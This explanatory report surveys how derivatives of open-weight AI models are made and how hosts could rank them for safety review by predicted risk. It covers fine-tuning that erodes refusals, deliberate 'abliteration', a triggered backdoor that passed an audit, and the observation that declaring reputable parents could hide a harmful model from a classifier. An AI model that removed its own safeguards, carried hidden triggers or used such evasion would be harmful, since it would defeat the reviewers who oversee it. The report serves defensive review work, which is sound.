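# Prioritising safety review of fine-tuned and derived open-weight AI models by predicted risk

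## What derivative models are and why their review needs an order

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and change. The weights are the trained parameters, usually billions of numbers, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. A company that keeps them private can watch how people use its model, filter inputs and outputs, and withdraw a version that turns out badly. It loses these controls once it publishes the weights. Casper, O’Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that users can switch off any filter that ships with an open-weight model, and that no one can reliably stop existing copies from circulating. They compare two OpenAI models. OpenAI went back to the previous version of GPT-4o after outside testers found that an April 2025 update had made the model flatter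 its users and encourage self-harm. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month.

A derivative is a model that someone makes from an already released model, called the base model. Many people publish their derivatives on a host, a platform such as Hugging Face or Civitai that stores and distributes models. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) found about 2,700 tagged derivatives of just four small base models. A full review, in which experts examine one derivative with tests suited to it, costs too much to repeat at that scale, so a host, auditor or public body has to decide which derivatives to look at first.

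### Four ways to make a derivative

Fine-tuning continues the training of a base model on new data. A lender might train a general chat model on past loan decisions so that it drafts credit assessments in the lender's house style. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a very common variant that takes less computing power, leaves the base model's weights unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter. For a d-by-d weight matrix W, LoRA learns two thin matrices, B (d by r) and A (r by d), and the adapted model uses W + (α/r)BA in place of W, where α is a constant that sets the adapter's strength. With d = 4,096 and r = 16, the two thin matrices hold about 131,000 numbers, under 1% of the 16.8 million in W. The adapter is therefore a small file, and it works only when loaded on top of the right base model. Hobbyists use adapters to teach an image model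 one illustrator's style from a modest set of drawings.

Weight editing changes a model's weights by direct calculation, without further training. It has harmless uses, such as repairing fine-tunes that have become less safe. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a software library that includes patches for this. A patch takes the difference between the model's weights before and after safety training and adds part of it back to the fine-tune, which takes seconds. Weight editing also includes "abliteration", which stops a model from declining harmful requests.

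Merging combines the weights of two or more existing models, most simply by averaging them. Someone with one fine-tune that writes good Portuguese and another that solves school mathematics can merge them and hope to get both skills. The parents' test results don't cover the merged model, which is a new set of weights that neither parent's maker has tried.

Compression stores the same model in less space, usually by quantization, which records each weight with fewer bits. A model with eight billion weights takes 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but only about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* suggests that publishers upload quantized versions for users with limited computing power. This kind of derivative is a repackaged copy, because its maker has compressed or converted a model without retraining it.

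A host's records only partly follow these lines. Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, the guide to the description file that accompanies each model, lists four relations a derivative can have to its base: finetune, adapter, merge or quantized. Weight editing is not on the list, so a model whose refusals someone has edited out has to be recorded under one of these four headings or under none. A model can also go through several steps, as when one person fine-tunes it, another merges the result with something else, and a third compresses the merge. Casper and colleagues note that these people may live in different jurisdictions.

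### Why a test of the base model does not carry over

A base model's passing its safety tests does not show that the models made from it are safe. The evidence goes back to 2023, when Qi, Zeng and colleagues published *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They wrote 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 grade every answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. Their main measure was the share of answers that got the worst grade. They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat, a Meta model with safety training, for a single pass on Alpaca, a popular set of general-purpose instructions that was not chosen to cause harm. That share rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. With Dolly, a similar data set, it rose from 0.6% to 12.1%. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI lets customers fine-tune without giving them the weights, it rose from 5.5%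 to 31.8% on Alpaca.

After training on harmless data, both models complied with requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning more often than with other harmful requests. Larger learning rates and smaller batches generally did more damage to safety, so two people who start with the same base model and the same data can produce derivatives that differ considerably in safety.

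Later work makes the size of the effect look even harder to guess. Seth and colleagues trained four newer models on up to five harmless subjects each, for 16 combinations, and averaged refusal rates over seven tests. Fifteen of the 16 fine-tunes refused less than the model they came from. Training on mathematics lowered the refusal rate by at most 5.6 percentage points. Training on code lowered it by 0.3 points for Qwen3-4B and 64.5 for Llama-3.2-3B. These are single runs, so small differences mean little, but the 64-point gap between the two coding fine-tunes is too large to be noise. Knowing only that a derivative was fine-tuned on code would not have revealed which of the two it resembled.

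Safety can move the other way as well. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) studied 357 models, nearly all of which they had fine-tuned from six small base models on the same 1,000 harmless examples in nine languages. After English training, Gemma-3-1B-IT complied with 65.5% of adversarial requests, up from 30.2%. The training settings were strong, but gentler ones still raised compliance to 44.1%. Qwen3-0.6B complied less after the same training, perhaps because the training had made it worse overall. Gemma-3-4B-IT should worry a reviewer most. Training in other languages generally lowered its compliance with English requests, but after Portuguese training it complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese, which an English-only test would have missed.

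Public fine-tunes show the same spread. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) put 1,100 high-risk medical questions to 15 models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of them, and two medical fine-tunes of Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe answers to 61.2% and 4.8%. Whether fine-tuning appears to raise or lower safety can depend on the test. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that a model with the same name as the 61.2% fine-tune was consistently safer after its medical training.

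It is still unclear why harmless data have this effect. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) sorts the proposed explanations into two groups. The first concerns the model. Safety training may affect only the first few words of an answer, it may depend on a sparse set of weights that new training easily disturbs, or the model may revert towards what it learned from the far larger body of original training data. The second group concerns the new data, for instance how closely they resemble the examples used in safety training. Seth and colleagues describe a popular account in which safety depends on a small, separable part of the weights, and add that other researchers dispute it. The dispute matters for triage because, if that part existed and its location were known, a reviewer could check it and skip the rest.

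Fine-tuning can weaken refusals by accident, but people also remove them deliberately, which takes little training. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b-Chat on 100 openly harmful examples, its rate of harmful answers rose to 80.0%. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, a few dozen training examples can undo current tamper-resistance methods within minutes. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning will undo any model's safeguards.

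The UK AI Security Institute recommends that auditors with full access fine-tune a base model adversarially before its release and measure the worst it can then do. This audit helps in deciding whether to publish the weights. It is less useful after release, because it shows how dangerous a derivative could become but doesn't identify which of several thousand derivatives have become that dangerous. It also can't cover what later developers teach the model using data the auditors never had.

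### What a reviewer may be looking for

A derivative model can be harmful in several ways that don't imply one another. The most studied is the loss of refusals, where the derivative answers requests that its base model declined. This matters less if the model contains little dangerous information, as may be the case for a very small one. A model can also lose its refusals in one area and keep them in others. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a credit-risk assistant on 1,035 loan decisions, and its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. On adversarial questions about fair lending, the rate fell from an already low 8.3% to zero, and 95.8% of answers included justifications that cited characteristics such as sex or religion.

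New training data can also add dangerous capability by teaching the model something harmful that the base model did badly or could not do. Casper and colleagues cite published variants fine-tuned for malicious tasks. Refusal counts are a poor measure of this added capability, because a model can decline crude requests and still be much more competent than its base model at a dangerous task when someone words the request professionally.

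Some derivatives specialise in illegal content. The most serious case is sexual imagery of children. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for producing it. These models are difficult to review because running them to inspect their output may itself create illegal material.

The last risk is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a particular trigger. Qi and colleagues built one in GPT-3.5 Turbo to see whether it would get past an audit. On plain harmful requests, the backdoored model gave harmful answers 4.2% of the time, close to the original model's 1.8%, so an auditor who did not know the trigger would have seen little sign of a problem. With the trigger added to the same requests, the rate was 63.3%.

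A derivative can have any of these faults without the others, so a score built to find one may be no better than guessing for the rest. The first question to ask about any published detector is therefore which sense of "harmful" it uses.

### The triage problem

Suppose N derivatives arrive and reviewers can fully examine only k of them. For derivative i, let xᵢ stand for everything the reviewer can observe cheaply: its description, its lineage (the record of which models and datasets went into it), how its weights differ from those of the base model, its answers to a short test. Let yᵢ be 1 if a full review would find it harmful and 0 if not. Nobody knows yᵢ beforehand. A risk score is a function s(x) that turns the observable features into one number, and the reviewers examine the k derivatives with the highest scores. The score is good to the extent that those k contain more of the harmful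 derivatives than another choice of k would. (If some harms are much worse than others, yᵢ can be an amount of harm in place of a yes or no, and s(x) then estimates that amount.)

Setting a cutoff in the ranking turns the score into a screen that flags every derivative above it. The counts below are invented for a queue of 10,000 derivatives and a budget of k = 500 full reviews.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
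|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 150 | 350 | 500 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 9,450 | 9,500 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Prevalence is the share of the queue that is harmful, 200 of 10,000, or 2%. The detection rate is the share of harmful derivatives that the screen flags, 150 of 200, or 75%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless ones that it flags, 350 of 9,800, or about 3.6%. Precision is the share of flagged derivatives that are harmful, 150 of 500, or 30%. Reviewers who picked 500 derivatives at random would expect to find 10 harmful ones, so the screen helps them find fifteen times as many. It also misses 50 harmful derivatives, which no one reviews.

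Precision is what the reviewers feel day to day, and it depends heavily on prevalence. With prevalence π, detection rate D and false positive rate F,

precision = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F).

If the prevalence of harmful derivatives drops from 2% to 0.2%, the same screen's precision drops from 30% to about 4%, because there are fewer harmful derivatives to find among nearly as many false alarms. A host can therefore learn very little about its own queue from a precision figure measured in a study where half the test models were harmful.

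AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how good a whole ranking is without setting a cutoff. It is the chance that the score places a randomly chosen harmful derivative above a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. AUROC doesn't depend on prevalence, so it is useful for comparing studies. But it gives every part of the ranking equal weight, while a reviewer who has time for only 500 models cares only about the top.

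For triage, the detection rate at the reviewers' actual budget is a more useful measure than AUROC. One score might rank half of the harmful derivatives at the very top of the queue and scatter the other half at random, while another might place all of them at random within the upper half. Both scores would have an AUROC of about 0.75, but the top 500 would contain about 104 harmful derivatives under the first and about 20 under the second.

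All of these measures require known values of y for the derivatives in the study, but few derivatives have a trustworthy label for y.

### How much a clean test proves

Reviewers often have to interpret a test in which a model gave no harmful answers. If a model fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p still plausible at 95% confidence makes this chance 0.05. For reasonably large n, that p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. So 300 trials without a failure show, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1%, and showing that it is below about 0.1% takes 3,000.

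In one of Qi and colleagues' set-ups, Llama-2-7b-Chat gave no harmful answers to 330 requests, which puts its rate of harmful answers below about 0.9% for requests of that kind. After fine-tuning on a harmless set of image-and-text instructions, the rate was 18.8%. The 0.9% bound was calculated correctly, but it applied only to the original weights, which fine-tuning had changed.

The bound also applies only to the kinds of request sampled. Those 330 requests included 30 from each category, and 30 clean answers about fraud, taken alone, bound the failure rate for fraud at roughly 10%. Clean answers in English give no bound for Portuguese, and clean answers to requests without a trigger give none for requests that contain it, however many the auditor tries.

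Reviewers can apply the same rule to derivatives. To check what their screen missed, they could draw 300 at random from the 9,500 unflagged derivatives in the table and review each one fully. If all 300 proved harmless, the harmful share of the unflagged derivatives would be below about 1%, which still allows for as many as 95 harmful ones. The table has 50, and a sample of 300 would miss all of them about one time in five.

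## Surveys of model hubs

Real queues are far longer than the hypothetical one of 10,000 derivatives. Hugging Face's public catalogue, *Models*, listed 3,192,960 models in late October 2026. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, counted 1.88 million around August 2025, which implies a gain of about 94,000 a month. IlSoftware.it's *NVIDIA acquista Hugging Face?* gives 2.26 million for the end of 2025, or a gain of 93,000 a month over the first ten months of 2026. The news digest baeke.info (2026), relaying a Hugging Face report, gives 2.43 million. If that also refers to the end of 2025, the gain was nearer 76,000 a month. These estimates imply a net gain of between 2,500 and 3,100 models a day. Actual uploads must be somewhat higher, because the totals exclude models that have since been deleted.

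凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, cites a larger figure from Hugging Face's autumn report, about 2 million new repositories in those ten months. Hugging Face also stores datasets and small applications as repositories, and the figure doesn't separate them from models.

Not every model on the site is a derivative, so it helps to look at one family, Qwen, a series of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Constellation Research quotes a Hugging Face count of 151,448 Qwen derivatives, with 180 to 210 more arriving each day through the first seven months of 2026. A team that could do 500 full reviews would use them all on less than three days of new Qwen derivatives. By the autumn report the count had passed 170,000, which fits that pace. Alibaba puts the figure at over 300,000, according to Business Standard's *Alibaba's Qwen AI models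 cross 3 billion downloads, overtake Meta, Google*. That is a company's statement about its own popularity, and it may include derivatives on other hosts.

Most models on Hugging Face are rarely downloaded. According to Hugging Face figures reported by baeke.info, people have downloaded 85.6% of the models fewer than 200 times each, while 99.2% of downloads go to just 1.5% of repositories. The exact shares are doubtful. Longpre and colleagues found 851,000 models above the 200-download line in 2025, but the 85.6% figure would leave only about 426,000 above it a year later. Lifetime downloads can't fall, so either the two counts define a download differently or a great many models have disappeared. Downloads are still clearly concentrated in a small share of models. Reviewers can't use popularity to rank the newest models, which have no downloads yet, though this concentration makes it tempting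 to start with the popular ones.

### Family trees from declared parents

Reviewers depend mostly on publishers' declarations to find out which models are derivatives, and of what. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, used those declarations to draw family trees for all of Hugging Face, which then held 1.86 million models. They collected each model's metadata, a short structured record with tags such as licence, language and task, from the site's listings, then fetched the model cards individually. A metadata tag can name a model's parent and the kind of derivation, and they linked parent to child wherever they found such a tag.

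The family tree of IBM's Granite 3.1 has 147 members over five generations. IBM's own model has five fine-tunes and 13 quantized copies as direct children. Only two of these 18, both fine-tunes, have children of their own. Elsewhere on the site, some lineages run to nearly 40 generations.

These trees contain only the relationships that people chose to record. They include 191,072 fine-tuning links, about one for every ten models on the site. The remaining models include base models, adapters and compressed copies, as well as an unknown number of fine-tunes whose makers left the tag blank.

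Laufer and colleagues then measured how far relatives resemble each other. They turned each model's metadata into a vector with one entry per term, equal to the number of times the term appears, weighted up if few other models use it. For two models with vectors a and b, the similarity is

a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖),

which is 1 when both records use the same terms in the same proportions and 0 when they have no terms in common. Members of one family were much more alike than random pairs, and the likeness generally fell as the number of generations between two models grew. Siblings, meaning fine-tunes of the same parent, were on average more alike than parent and child. Laufer and colleagues got the same broad pattern from five other measures, some of which used the text of the model cards.

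They infer that fine-tuners tend to change the same things in the same direction. Part of the sibling effect may come from the measure, though, since two siblings both carry a tag with their parent's name and the parent doesn't. The bigger limitation for triage is that similar descriptions don't show that related models behave alike. Li and colleagues' two medical fine-tunes shared a base model but differed widely in safety.

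Model descriptions also get less detailed further down the family tree. Nearly every model with a recorded relative has a model card, but a child's card is on average about 5,000 characters shorter than its parent's, or roughly half the length. About 30% of derivatives' cards contain the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". Laufer and colleagues found this wording only among fine-tunes and adapters, and suspect that the training software writes these cards. Such a card probably reflects a template more than the maker's knowledge of the model.

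The licence tag also changes on 15% of parent–child links, usually towards fewer restrictions and sometimes in apparent breach of the parent's terms. For example, Google's Gemma licence prohibits sexual chatbots and requires people to pass its terms on, but Gemma derivatives that change licence most often move to one without these conditions. A reviewer therefore can't work out the permitted uses from the derivative's licence alone. Fine-tunes also list fewer languages than their parents, and increasingly list only English. They may still answer in the languages they no longer list, so this tag is a poor guide to which languages to test.

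### Which kinds of derivative people download

Longpre and colleagues had access to Hugging Face's internal download records from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 in total. The 851,000 models that remained accounted for 97.6% of all downloads. Because the metadata often omit how someone made a model, the researchers hired annotators to work it out from model cards, papers and code. The annotators covered 2,875 models, chosen from the 200 most downloaded in each week, which together received 49.6% of downloads. (In its spring report, Hugging Face (2026) gives 49.6% as the share of the top 200 models, which looks like a misreading of this sample.)

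Among these popular models, those made by supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example inputs with the desired outputs, accounted for 21% of downloads. Continued pretraining, which extends a model's original training, accounted for 16%, and quantization for 4%. The paper's figures for models that went through a second round of changes are inconsistent, because the three largest kinds add up to 16% of downloads, while the stated total for all models with two or more rounds is 7%.

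The 4% figure for quantization is a five-year average and understates its present importance. Quantized models made up 1.1% of downloads in 2023, 3.8% in 2024 and 12.2% in 2025. Merges made up only 1.3% in 2025. Over the most recent year of the data, three organisations that mainly repackage other developers' models accounted for more than 22% of downloads. Many users therefore run a repackaged copy, and a host that removed copies from its list would miss much of a model's reach.

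Download counts are an imperfect measure of use. Longpre and colleagues mention a popular program for running models that downloads one small, old model every time its developers test their code. A single download can also serve thousands of people.

### A census of uncensored models

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) looked specifically for models whose makers had deliberately removed refusals, whereas the two surveys above did not single out harmful models. The researchers searched Hugging Face's model and dataset listings for 55 keywords, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and went through everything that 15 prolific accounts had published, which yielded 17,727 candidate repositories. Their analysis covers January 2024 to early March 2026.

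The researchers used GPT-5, an OpenAI language model, to sort the candidates into five classes. GPT-5 rejected 5,367 of them (30%) as false hits, so a suggestive keyword is weak evidence by itself. The other 12,360 were 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 repackaged copies, 547 merges and 178 datasets that the researchers class as malicious.

10a Labs had GPT-5 classify each repository once, and nobody checked its answers against human judgement, so the census's precision and detection rate are both unknown. Precision, the share of entries that are correct, would be easy to estimate to within six percentage points at 95% confidence by checking a random sample of 300 of the 12,360 repositories by hand. The detection rate is much harder to estimate because it depends on models that the search never returned.

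Producers in the survey published about 89 originals a month over the 22 months before November 2025, and about 338 a month over the next four and a half months. The rise coincided with the release of an automated tool that lets people without specialist knowledge remove refusals. Users of the tool made 55.5% of new originals in November and 54% in early 2026.

If that share held for the whole period, about 155 originals a month were still made with other methods, well above the earlier 89, so the tool would explain most but not all of the increase. This calculation is rough because 21% of originals in the census give no indication of the technique, and some of those may also have been made with the tool. The number of producers grew from roughly 640 to at least 1,055. Of these, 61% published only one model, while 22 accounts made 31% of all the originals.

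These numbers allow a rough estimate of prevalence, at least for models that advertise their lack of refusals. Uploads of all the kinds of model in the census peaked at between 879 and 1,077 a month in early 2026, roughly 1% of the site's monthly growth. The share is higher for Qwen. 10a Labs' percentages imply about 3,800 Qwen-based repositories, or 2.5% of the 151,448 derivatives that Hugging Face counted some months later. The share would have been slightly higher in March, when there were fewer derivatives. The 2% prevalence in the invented queue is therefore roughly right for this one kind of model, though these figures don't establish whether every uncensored model should count as harmful.

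### Grouping copies by origin

Excluding datasets, the census contains 12,182 model repositories. Its most useful result for triage is that 67% of them only repackage a model that someone else has already altered. If reviewers group each copy with the altered model it repackages and examine only that model, the queue shrinks to about a third before anyone computes a risk score.

| Kind of model repository | Before grouping | After grouping |
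|---|---|---|
| Original uncensored models | 3,471 | 3,471 |
| Repackaged copies | 8,164 | 0 |
| Merges | 547 | 547 |
| Total | 12,182 | 4,018 |

The average original has 2.4 copies, but the copies are unevenly spread. Other accounts have made about 1,800 copies of the 192 originals from one producer. Reviewing those 192 models would also cover their copies, nearly 2,000 repositories in all, or about 16% of the total. Reviewers should also combine the download counts of each original and its copies. Otherwise a widely used model can appear little used because its downloads are split among a dozen copies.

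Grouping works only when a copy's origin is known. 10a Labs could not identify the base model of 777 repositories, mostly copies of models with made-up names and no base-model tag. Even if all of these were copies that had to stay in the queue individually, grouping would still reduce the queue to 4,795 entries, 39% of the original number, with very little work.

Three accounts made 52% of the copies, and the largest alone made 36%. If those three reliably named the parent of every copy, the host could group about half of the copies by parent. The 52% may be a little too high, since 10a Labs read some prolific accounts in full and found the rest by keyword. One of the three accounts has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but copies of a model on other accounts and sites remain when one account disappears. If the original is gone, a reviewer can examine the least compressed copy instead.

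A verdict on the original doesn't automatically hold for every copy. Strong compression can change how a model behaves, and uploaders choose the "quantized" label themselves, so someone could apply it to a model they had retrained or backdoored. A sensible precaution is to run the same short set of prompts through the original and a few copies before extending the verdict, although this wouldn't expose a backdoor with an unknown trigger.

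The two-thirds figure also comes from uncensored models, and the share of copies among other models on the site could be quite different. Of Granite 3.1's 18 direct children, 13 are copies, which suggests that ordinary models have many copies too, but this is only one family.

### Models that do not announce themselves

Press counts rely on similar evidence. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a 2026 story from the American broadcaster NPR carried by WXXI News, reports that Hugging Face lists over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024. The story also quotes the author of the automated tool, but he is not the source of these figures. It doesn't mention whether the 6,000 include copies. If they do, in the proportion that 10a Labs found, only about 1,800 are originals.

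A count like this can include only models that somebody has labelled. Many dangerous derivatives would have no such label, often without any intent to conceal the danger. For example, Seth and colleagues' Llama-3.2-3B lost much of its refusal behaviour through training on ordinary code. A developer who published that model would honestly describe it as a coding assistant, and the 55 keywords would probably not find it. Developers who do want to conceal what a model does can give it a bland name. The search also left out private repositories and other hosts, including the Chinese site ModelScope.

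The keyword search may have missed many uncensored models, judging by two 2025 studies that 10a Labs cites. Sokhansanj profiled 8,608 such models, and Lin and colleagues found about 11,000 using a classifier based on links between models. 10a Labs' own total is close to the second figure, although Lin and colleagues published before the automated tool appeared and output rose sharply. If both teams had searched equally well for the same thing, 10a Labs' later count should have been clearly larger. The evidence is weak because the two teams may have been searching for different things.

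Ecologists have a standard way of estimating how many animals two incomplete surveys both missed. If one survey finds n₁ animals, another finds n₂, and m appear in both, the total population is about n₁n₂/m. If two surveys found 12,000 and 11,000 uncensored models, with 8,000 in common (an invented overlap), the estimated total would be 16,500, compared with the 15,000 they found between them. The formula assumes that a model found by one survey is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. Models with obvious names are easy for everyone to find, which inflates the overlap and makes the estimate too low. 10a Labs also does not report how many of its models the earlier studies had already found.

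Testing a random sample of models with unremarkable names would be a more direct check, but the sample would have to be large. If 300 reviews found no harmful models, the harmful share could still be almost 1%. On a site with 3.19 million models, that is nearly 32,000 models, more than twice as many as in the whole 10a Labs census. About 790 reviews would have to find no harmful models to show that the unannounced harmful models don't outnumber the announced uncensored ones.

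## Predicting risk from lineage, descriptions and training data

The easiest evidence to collect about a derivative is on its own page, which gives its name, tags, description, declared base model and datasets, and a link to the account's other uploads. A host can collect all of this without running the model. Testing is far slower. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) allows at least ten minutes just to install one language model. At that rate, installing all 3.19 million models on Hugging Face would take one machine about 60 years.

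Most model pages contain little information. In *Responsible AI in the OSS*, Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues examined 456,545 ready-to-use models that Hugging Face hosted in June 2024. Excluding placeholder text inserted by some training software, they found evaluations for 15.9% of the models and descriptions of risks or limitations for 2.2%. They could find the training data's size for only 17,260 models, under 4%.

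A blank risk section is therefore almost useless as a warning, because about 97.8% of all models have one. Even if every harmful model had one, selecting only models with blank risk sections would raise the share of harmful models in a queue from 2% to 2.04%.

Chakraborti and colleagues also looked at who writes risk sections, using 7,092 models with unusually complete records. Larger teams wrote them more often, and accounts with many models wrote them less often. Models with a reported evaluation had about 2.5 times the odds of also having a description of risks. Company ownership made no reliable difference in this sample, but among 789 models from a performance leaderboard, companies' models were less likely to have a risk section. These factors predict careful documentation, which may have little to do with harm.

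A few prolific accounts produce many of the uncensored models, so an account's earlier uploads may predict risk more directly. But most producers in the 10a Labs census had published only one uncensored model, so reviewers could not have predicted it from the account's history.

### How UFinder uses a model's relatives

UFinder, Lin and colleagues' system, fills gaps in a model's page with information about related models. In one example, a model's page doesn't mention safeguards but names its training dataset, which contains harmful material. The researchers inferred that the model was probably uncensored. When they tested it, it answered 93% of harmful prompts without refusing.

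UFinder's graph has a node for each of 17,104 language models and 1,309 datasets. Its edges, all taken from metadata, run from each parent to whatever was made from it. They connect base models to their fine-tunes, merges, compressed copies, edited versions and duplicates. They also connect datasets to the models trained on them, and models to the datasets generated with them.

Each node starts with a list of numbers called its feature vector. An embedding model converts the description and declared parents on the node's page into 4,096 numbers, so that similar texts get similar numbers. A further code records whether the node is a model or a dataset.

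A neural network called GATv2 then mixes each node's information with that of its neighbours. For a node v and a neighbour u, with starting vectors h_v and h_u, it computes

e_vu = aᵀ LeakyReLU(W[h_v ‖ h_u]),

α_vu = exp(e_vu) / Σₖ exp(e_vk),

h′_v = Σᵤ α_vu W h_u.

The first line joins the two vectors end to end and reduces them to one number, e_vu, which measures how much u matters to v. LeakyReLU is a function that shrinks negative values, and the network learns W and a during training. The second line turns these numbers into weights that add up to 1 over all of v's neighbours. The third takes the weighted sum. A fine-tune's new vector can then give a lot of weight to a toxic dataset and very little to a reputable base model.

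A final classifier uses each model's new vector to compute the probabilities that the model is "censored" or "uncensored", and UFinder assigns the label with the higher probability. A host could instead rank its review queue by the "uncensored" probability, although Lin and colleagues evaluate only the binary labels. A separate classifier labels datasets as safety-processed, stripped of refusals, or containing harmful content.

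UFinder learns from a small set of known cases: 1,218 uncensored models, 1,218 censored models, 89 uncensored datasets and 82 censored datasets. Using these, it labelled 11,598 of the 17,104 models (68%) as uncensored.

### What the accuracy figures cover

Lin and colleagues measured accuracy by five-fold cross-validation. They trained the classifier on four fifths of the known cases, tested it on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until every case had been used for testing.

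| Method | Accuracy on known models |
|---|---|
| UFinder | 98.85% |
| UFinder without dataset nodes | 98.32% |
| Label propagation (a simpler graph method) | 86.95% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, a language model, reading the metadata | 85.43% |
| Keyword matching | 74.18% |

Without the datasets, UFinder finds 13 fewer of the 2,436 known models, a drop of about half a percentage point, so the links between models and datasets help less than the toxic-dataset example suggests. It is also hard to say how much the graph itself helps, because UFinder learned from the known cases and the keyword and Llama methods did not. A fairer comparison, which is missing, would train an ordinary classifier on the same page text without any edges. The result would matter to a host because a text classifier is much easier to run and maintain than a graph of the whole site.

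The bigger problem is that nobody tested the models to assign the known labels. Of the 1,218 uncensored models, 352 came from a directory of such models and 866 had the tag "uncensored" on their own pages. The censored ones came from companies and other official organisations whose descriptions claim safety training. For most models, UFinder therefore predicts a label from the same page the label was taken from. It may also have learned to tell a company's writing from a hobbyist's. Neither group includes the cases that reviewers most need help with, such as a hobbyist's coding assistant that has lost its refusals by accident.

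Compressed copies may have made the test even easier. About three quarters of the models that UFinder labelled uncensored are compressed versions of other models. If models were assigned to the five folds at random, copies of the same model would have ended up in both the training and test portions.

Even if UFinder's 98.85% accuracy is taken at face value, its precision could be much lower in a real review queue. Half of the known models are uncensored. If only 2% of a queue were uncensored and UFinder had the same error rate on both classes, about 64% of the models it flagged would be uncensored.

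UFinder wrongly labelled Meta's Llama-3.2-1B uncensored because the model's page honestly warns about unpredictable outputs. It also missed a dataset that its maker calls uncensored, because most of the dataset's relatives were censored. Someone who wanted to hide a harmful model could exploit this reliance on relatives by declaring reputable parents. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that misleading metadata limits the method.

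### Checking the labels by running models

Lin and colleagues also ran 106 models on 55 harmful prompts, five from each of 11 categories. They counted an answer as a refusal if it contained any of 227 stock phrases, and had two language models score how harmful each answer was. UFinder had labelled 84 of the 106 models uncensored, and all 84 proved to be so.

The researchers picked 12 models for each of four ways of making an uncensored model, then added the base models of those 48 to reach 84. If the 84 were a simple random sample, this result would put UFinder's precision above about 96% at 95% confidence. The evidence is weaker than that because compressed copies make up three quarters of all the positives but supplied only 12 of the picks. Even if all 12 were correctly flagged, the error rate among compressed copies could be as high as 22%.

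"Uncensored" also covers a wide range of behaviour. On average, the 84 models answered 69% of the prompts without a refusal phrase, compared with 23% for the 22 censored models. One merged model answered 58%. A host concerned only with models that comply with nearly everything would probably confirm fewer than 84.

The check provides very little evidence about how many uncensored models UFinder missed. UFinder labelled 5,506 models censored. Even if the 22 tested models were a random sample of these and all proved to be censored, about 13% of the 5,506, or some 700 models, could still be uncensored. This estimate also excludes any uncensored models outside the pool that Lin and colleagues collected.

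Searches for words like "uncensored" returned 15,732 of the 17,104 models in that pool (92%), so the 68% share of positives can't be used as an estimate of prevalence on Hugging Face. The 11,598 positives are about 0.6% of the roughly 1.88 million models on the site in August 2025. That figure is a lower bound because keyword searches can miss relevant models.

Within that group, metadata can help a host review the worst cases first. Lin and colleagues matched 61 tags against each page to identify each model's purpose, and the result was correct for 93 of 100 models checked by hand. The tags indicated sexual role-play for 3,446 models and offensive cybersecurity for 413. A host that considers offensive cybersecurity more dangerous could begin with those 413. Hugging Face's warning tag, "not for all audiences", is less useful as a filter because only 16.5% of the positives had it.

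### Base models that never had safeguards

The most downloaded model on the list, with almost 20 million downloads, is the original 7-billion-weight base model from the French company Mistral. It never had refusals to remove, but Lin and colleagues count every model without proper safeguards as uncensored, regardless of why it lacks them.

This choice affects estimates of how widely people use such models. The positives average 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total. Five of the ten most downloaded are plain base models like Mistral's, and these five account for about 50 million downloads, or 28% of the total. An estimate of how often people download models with deliberately removed refusals would need to exclude them.

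The meaning of the label also affects ranking. If it means "complies with harmful requests", a fine-tune of Mistral's base model is likely to get the label unless its maker added safety training, so the declared base model alone is a strong predictor. The same fine-tune may not qualify if the label means "more harmful than the model it came from". A host has to choose between these meanings before it trains a classifier, because a classifier trained on one will waste reviewers' time when they want the other.

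Lin and colleagues' tests also give some idea of which derivations pass on a parent model's behaviour. The percentages are the share of harmful prompts that models answered without a refusal phrase.

| Kind of derivative | Base models | Derivatives |
|---|---|---|
| Trained or fine-tuned on uncensored data | 20.6% | 77.6% |
| Abliterated | 12.5% | 68.0% |
| Merged | 62.5% | 65.8% |
| Compressed | 71.9% | 68.1% |

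Compressed copies behaved much like their parents, which supports grouping copies with the model they repackage. Merged models were close to their parents' average. Fine-tunes' behaviour depended on the new training data, and the parent's behaviour was a poor guide to it. Each row covers only a dozen derivatives, all of which UFinder had already labelled uncensored, so the table can't show how often compression makes a safe model unsafe.

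### Scoring individual training examples

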